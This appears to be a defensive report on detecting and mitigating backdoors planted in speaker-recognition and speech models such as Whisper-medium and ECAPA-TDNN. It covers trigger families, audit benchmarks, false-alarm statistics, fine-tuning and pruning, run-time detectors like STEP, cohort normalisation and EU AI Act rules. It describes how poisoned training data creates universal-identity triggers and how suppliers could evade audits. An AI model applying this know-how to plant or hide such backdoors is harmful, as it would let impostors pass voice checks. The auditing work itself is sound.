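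The trigger's scope is the set of people it is meant to match, and it affects which methods can find it:

| Scope | Published example | Expected effect on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Guo and colleagues | All speakers move closer together |
| A group of similar speakers | Zhai and colleagues | Speakers move closer within each group |
| One training speaker and people who resemble that speaker | Fortier and colleagues | Little change among ordinary speakers |

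The geometry check tests for crowding, so it should do best on the first row and could fail completely on the last. Reporting results for each scope would show this difference.

Withholding a whole family of triggers keeps every trigger of that type out of development. If developers had tones at some frequencies and the test used tones at others, a method could pass by learning about tones in general. Many families could be withheld. *GDBack* reviews attacks that use ambient sounds, individual speech sounds and hidden messages, among others, and adds its own, which changes the relative timing of the frequencies in a voice.

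Each family also needs several triggers. *You Are the Trigger* tested four more people's voices as triggers in Whisper-medium. The backdoor responded to between 49.9% and 67.7% of their recordings on average, well below the 90.2% for the original target, Judi Dench. A benchmark that used only Dench's voice would overstate how strong such backdoors usually are, and perhaps how easy they are to detect.

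The organisers should check every planted trigger against matched clean models, because a clean model may already accept it for most speakers, as ECAPA-TDNN did in *MASTERKEY*. The most important test case is a universal identity in a speaker model with an equal error rate near 1%. Nobody has published one yet, so the organisers may struggle to produce it. They could use separate scoring networks or low thresholds, where the geometry is less of an obstacle, but they should report those results separately from results on older, weaker models.

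The final test could follow TrojAI's procedure, with auditors submitting software and a fixed alarm threshold. Methods that need the model's weights should be ranked separately from those that use only queries.

### Misses and the worst family

The report should first give the result for the family with the lowest detection rate. Suppose a method catches all 20 backdoored models in each of three families and four out of 20 in a fourth. It catches 80% overall, but a supplier who knows the results will choose the fourth family, where it catches only 20%. ISO gives the same reason for reporting attack species separately.

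Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. Suppose the final test contains 60 backdoored models, 20 from each of three withheld families, and the method catches them all. If the models are independent, the calculation behind the rule of 3 gives the highest miss rate *m* still reasonably compatible with this result:

$$(1-m)^{60}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx4.9\%$$

The method could therefore miss about one backdoored model in 20. Each family has only 20 models, so the upper limit on the miss rate for a single family is 14%. To bring that limit below 5% for every family, the method would have to detect all of 59 backdoored models in each, or 177 in total.

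The limit is much weaker for trigger families that are not in the test. Models with the same kind of trigger tend to be caught or missed together, so for this purpose the sample is three families, not 60 models. If those three had been a random sample of all possible families, and the method caught or missed each family as a whole, a perfect score would be compatible with missing 63% of families. The auditor would learn more about unfamiliar triggers by adding a fourth family than by adding 20 more models to the first three.

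### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Half the models in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge had backdoors. Among models on sale, the share is unknown but presumably far lower, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. If a share π of models have backdoors, and a method catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

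$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, a method that catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones will catch 95 of the 100 and also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, will be correct.

| Share of models with backdoors | Alarms that are correct | Backdoored models among those that pass |
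|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 19,000 |

The last column looks reassuring in the bottom row mostly because backdoors are rare there. One model in 1,000 would have a backdoor without any audit, and passing the audit makes a backdoor about 19 times less likely.

For half the alarms in the bottom row to be correct, the method could flag no more than about one clean model in 1,050. By the rule of 3, showing this with 95% confidence would take tests on more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. A speaker benchmark is unlikely to have that many clean models.

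A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a model that failed both would have about a 27% chance of having a backdoor. TrojAI's detectors tended to misclassify the same clean models, so a second method of the same type would help less. A different kind of test, such as trying a suspicious sound on a new panel of speakers, would probably help more.

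### Attackers who resemble the test designers

All these rates come from backdoors that the benchmark's designers thought of and managed to plant. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control in the February 2021 image round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300. Training more models would cover more of that range, but it would not add a type of trigger that was missing from the designers' list.

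A malicious supplier can read the benchmark's published description and choose a backdoor method it doesn't cover. The designers can add new attacks as they appear, but a benchmark completed in October 2026 would probably not have included the timing changes that *GDBack* described in November. Inviting outside teams to plant backdoors using their own methods would widen the range, but those teams would still mostly be researchers working from the same literature. An audit that missed 5% of their backdoored models could miss a much higher share of those from a supplier who had found a different method.

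## Deciding what to do with an audited model

The people who decide whether to deploy a speaker model may know little about backdoors, so they will rely on the wording of the audit report. They need to know which kinds of trigger the auditor looked for and how often the auditor's method finds backdoors that use them.

### What the audit report can claim

Suppose an auditor has presented 4,000 sounds to a model with a panel of 300 enrolled people. The following statement, with invented figures, would be justified:

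> The laboratory had full access to the weights of version 2.1 and used cosine scoring with a threshold of 0.6, which gave a false accept rate of 0.1% on a panel of 300 people. It presented 400 tones, 600 clicks and noises, 2,700 real and synthetic voices, and 300 voices with altered pitch or loudness, all through a simulated telephone line. None matched more than nine people on the panel. The model's geometry prevents any single sound from matching more than 22% of the panel. On models with planted backdoors, the method detected 38 of 40 triggered by tones, 31 of 40 triggered by synthetic voices and 12 of 40 triggered by changes in pitch or loudness. It wrongly flagged three of 60 clean models. The laboratory did not test combinations of sounds, audio from a phone app or later versions of the model.

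Nine matches out of 300 are few enough to conclude, with 95% confidence across all 4,000 sounds, that no sound matches more than 10% of similar people. Given the results on planted backdoors, the method would probably miss a trigger based on pitch or loudness.

The same audit could also lead to this statement, which overclaims:

> The model contains no backdoor. It withstood 1.2 million attacks with a false accept rate of 0.1%, in line with ISO/IEC 30107-3.

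The 1.2 million attacks are 4,000 sounds, each tested against 300 people, so someone looking only at the average could easily miss one sound that matched the entire panel. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover tampering during training, and testing a list of sounds, however long, can't show that a model has no backdoor.

### Rejecting the model or asking for its history

The buyer has several options, and each leaves some risk:

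| Option | What it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the model | The suspect model | The same doubts about its replacement |
| Demand training records | Some doubt about honest mistakes | False or incomplete records |
| Retrain from scratch | Changes the supplier made to the weights | Poisoned recordings |
| Fine-tune or prune | Some backdoors | Backdoors that survive the repair |
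| Deploy with safeguards | Many opportunities to use a backdoor | Triggers the safeguards miss |

If the auditor has found a sound that matches many people on a second panel, the buyer should reject the model, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. The decision is harder when a weight classifier has flagged the model but the auditor has found no such sound. If backdoors are rare, most of these flags will be false alarms. Rejecting a clean model still does the buyer little harm when a similar one is available, but a buyer who needs a model for an uncommon language may have no alternative and will have to investigate further.

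The most useful records the supplier can provide are the training recordings, the code and settings, and the name of any public model the supplier started from. The auditor can search the recordings for any whose embeddings are suspiciously close to the average, as in Guo and colleagues' "sniper" defence. The auditor can also compare the supplied model with the original public model to see which weights the supplier changed.

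A dishonest supplier can leave the poisoned recordings out of the records. The buyer could check by retraining the model from the records, but might as well then deploy the retrained copy. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one layer of defence, along with careful data sourcing, run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models that AI developers now use.

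### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on clean recordings, in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, since some of them may serve only the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combined the two, using fine-tuning to restore the accuracy lost in pruning. The combination stopped most attacks that aimed for one particular wrong answer. In a traffic sign model where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, it reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

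Later results on speech are less encouraging. In *GDBack*, 50 training passes through a small set of clean recordings barely weakened the backdoor in an ECAPA-TDNN model that identified speakers from a fixed list. Pruning weakened it substantially only when the model also became noticeably less accurate. In *EmoBack* (2024), which used emotional tones of voice as triggers, pruning also tended to lower accuracy and attack success together, although light pruning spread over many layers could weaken the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. In *Fake the Real* (2023), fine-tuning halved the attack's effect on a model that recognises spoken commands, but after 20 passes had reduced it only slightly on a speaker recognition model.

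The main exception is *You Are the Trigger*, where fine-tuning Whisper-medium on clean speech left the backdoor responding to at most 2.3% of the target's recordings, and to none in two of the three set-ups. Fine-tuning worked even without recordings of the target, though it may be less reliable for models that handle both speech and text. Speaker models may be harder to repair because they have to tell voices apart, whereas Whisper transcribes what any voice says. *Fake the Real* gives a similar explanation, but this can't account for *GDBack*, whose trigger is a change in timing, not a voice. None of these experiments tried to remove a universal identity from a verification model.

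TrojAI's organisers scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$F=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{U_1}{U_0}$$

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the model's corresponding accuracies on ordinary inputs. A repair that cut attack success from 92% to 23% and accuracy from 95% to 92% would score about 0.73. For a speaker model, *U* could be the share of genuine callers accepted at a fixed false accept rate.

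In an image classification test that Reese and colleagues describe, simple pruning scored 0.52, left an attack success rate of 24%, and reduced accuracy to 71% on backdoored models and 51% on clean ones. A better method left an attack success rate of 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or above, but it was trained on 288 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Nobody has published a comparable collection of speaker models.

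A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure *A*₀ or *A*₁, so they can't tell whether a repair has worked. The best substitute is to try the same repair on models with planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is "still unsolved" and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor if the new recordings are poisoned, which is how Guo and colleagues planted theirs. The buyer has to audit the repaired model again and recompute the stored embeddings of customers already enrolled.

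### Checking calls for triggers

A buyer who deploys the model can start with safeguards that don't depend on the type of trigger. If a voice match alone never authorises a payment, the attacker needs a second secret. The buyer should also limit failed attempts by phone number, not only by account, because an attacker with a universal identity can move from one customer to the next. Comparing calls across accounts may reveal the same voice being used for several customers, though sometimes the caller will be a carer or relative with a good reason.

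Run-time detectors examine the audio of each call. *STEP* makes 26 altered copies of a recording and checks whether the model's decision changes. Fifteen copies mix in other people's speech, which should change the decision for an ordinary voice but not for a trigger that overrides everything else. The other 11 have changes such as added noise or echo, which should not affect the decision for an ordinary voice but may stop a delicate trigger from working. The detector learns how the decisions change for ordinary recordings and flags unusual patterns. It needs only the model's final decisions, so it works even through query interfaces that return nothing else.

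*STEP* had an average equal error rate of 4.54% across seven kinds of trigger in a speaker identification model, compared with 13.54% for STRIP, an older detector that relies on mixing alone. The gap was widest for triggers that alter the whole recording, with rates of 7.5% against 30.2% for room echo and 6.8% against 29.7% for emotional speech. In the verification test with Zhai and colleagues' tones, *STEP*'s equal error rate was 1.2%. At an error rate of 4.54%, a call centre with 10,000 genuine calls a day would flag about 450 of them and need another way to check those callers. The researchers have not tested *STEP* against attackers who try to evade it.

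*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) adapted STRIP for models that recognise spoken commands. With the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary recordings, it missed between 0% and 10% of those with triggers. A second network, meant to remove the trigger from flagged recordings, reduced attack success from at least 98% to below 10%. This cleaning also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary recordings by up to 36 percentage points. A bank has little need for this second step, since it can ask a flagged caller for other proof of identity.

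Filtering every call is a poor substitute for detection. When *GDBack* removed frequencies above 3,400 hertz, attack success stayed between 97% and 99% in all three models, while accuracy on ordinary speech fell from about 99% to below 14% in two of them. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), the trigger combined a raised voice pitch with a high tone, and the attack still succeeded more than 65% of the time with the tone removed.

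*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for that trigger. It examines the recordings in a user's account for unusual pitch and high-frequency energy, and a second network then rechecks the accounts. With the detector in place, the attack's success rate was 4.2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, 11.1% on VoxCeleb and 15.2% on the two combined, compared with the 95% to 100% that the attack's inventors reported. The first stage wrongly flagged 1.4% of LibriSpeech accounts and 3.0% of VoxCeleb accounts that had no trigger. The detector looks for signs of one known attack, so these figures are little evidence of how well it would catch other triggers.

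All these detectors rely on something unusual in the sound or in its response to changes, so they could miss a trigger that is a person's live voice.

### Comparing each caller with a cohort

Even a live voice gives itself away if it scores highly against everybody. A bank can check for this with score normalisation, using only the half that compares the caller with a cohort, a fixed group of other people:

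$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the normalised score (*s* − μ)/σ, *s* is the caller's score against the claimed customer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the caller's scores against the cohort. Suppose a genuine customer scores 0.75 against their own enrolment and averages 0.1 against the cohort, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their normalised score is 6.5. A trigger that scores 0.75 against everyone also averages 0.75 against the cohort, so its normalised score is about zero. A system that required at least 3 would accept the customer and reject the trigger.

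A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, gives a more general limit. If the system requires a normalised score of at least *k*, the share *c* of the cohort that any one sound can match is:

$$c\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

With *k* = 3, no sound can match more than 10% of the cohort. The limit depends only on the scores, so it also holds for a supplier's scoring network, which the geometry check doesn't cover. With embeddings and cosine scoring, a cohort of 300 adds 300 quick comparisons to each call.

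This is arithmetic, not a test on a backdoored model, and the protection could fail in several ways:

- The limit carries over to customers only if they resemble the cohort. A supplier who knew the cohort could train the trigger to match everyone except those people, so the bank should choose the cohort itself and keep it secret.
- A system that averages this score with the one for the enrolled customer could give the trigger half the genuine customer's score, 3.25 in the example, which would pass. The bank therefore needs a separate minimum for the caller's own normalised score.
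- A trigger that matches fewer than 10% of people can still get through, including one of a set of tones that each cover a small group.
- A scoring network could give the trigger exactly the same score against everyone. The standard deviation would then be zero and the formula would break down, so the system should reject any such caller.

Some genuine customers also have voices that resemble many others, and normalisation will lower their scores. Before choosing *k*, the bank should measure how many of these customers it would reject.

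### Running two models together

A second model can provide another check. Unnervik and colleagues, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, paired two face recognition models and flagged images on which they disagreed. The models' embeddings are not directly comparable, so the researchers trained a translator between them:

$$e'=We+c$$

The translator multiplies one model's embedding *e* by a matrix *W* and adds a vector *c*, both trained to bring the result as close as possible to the other model's embedding of the same image. Training took about 13,000 unlabelled images and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Both models then process each new image, and the system flags the image if the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the other model's embedding is too low. The method doesn't require access to the weights or require either model to be clean.

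They tested it with two designs, FaceNet and InsightFace, and planted backdoors in copies of FaceNet. Each backdoor let one chosen impostor pass as one chosen victim when a small pattern appeared on the impostor's face. The table shows the results at three settings, which differ in the share of ordinary images that the pair flagged.

| Ordinary images flagged | Triggered images missed, average | Triggered images missed, worst pairing | Images with the pattern flagged by clean pairs |
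|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 91% | 0% |
| 1% | 22% | 49% | 0–4% |
| 5% | 4% | 13% | 13–31% |

At the 5% setting, the pairs missed few attacks, but clean pairs, which had no backdoor for the pattern to activate, also flagged 13% to 31% of images with the pattern. Those images came from a different collection than the one used to choose the setting, so a bank should set its own alarm level using real calls.

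Comparing embeddings from two models may be less effective at catching a universal identity than a backdoor with one victim. Suppose the second model is clean, and its translated embedding shows where the attacker's voice should be in the suspect model. Because the trigger matches everyone, it probably also matches a speaker at that position, so the two embeddings would be fairly similar and the system might not flag the call.

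A simpler option is to enrol every customer in both models and accept a caller only if both models do. If a trigger matches 92% of customers in the suspect model but only 1% in the other, it can pass as at most 1% of them. The pair will also reject more genuine callers, between 3% and 6% if each model rejects 3%. The buyer should choose models from different suppliers with different training data, and test both on the same panel. A second model doesn't always help, because Guo and colleagues' trigger matched more than half the speakers in two clean models.

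### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison their training data or pre-trained components. These components could include a supplier's speaker model.

However, a voice login will usually fall outside this rule. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A call-centre product that also checks callers' voices against a list of known fraudsters has a second purpose, so it may not qualify for the exclusion.

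The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when the requirements for systems on this list would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer whose system might be high-risk should check which date is in force.

A buyer who wants protection against backdoors will usually have to write it into the contract. The contract could give an independent auditor access to the weights, require the supplier to provide training records and announce every new version, and let the buyer withdraw if a later test finds a sound that the model matches to more than an agreed share of people.
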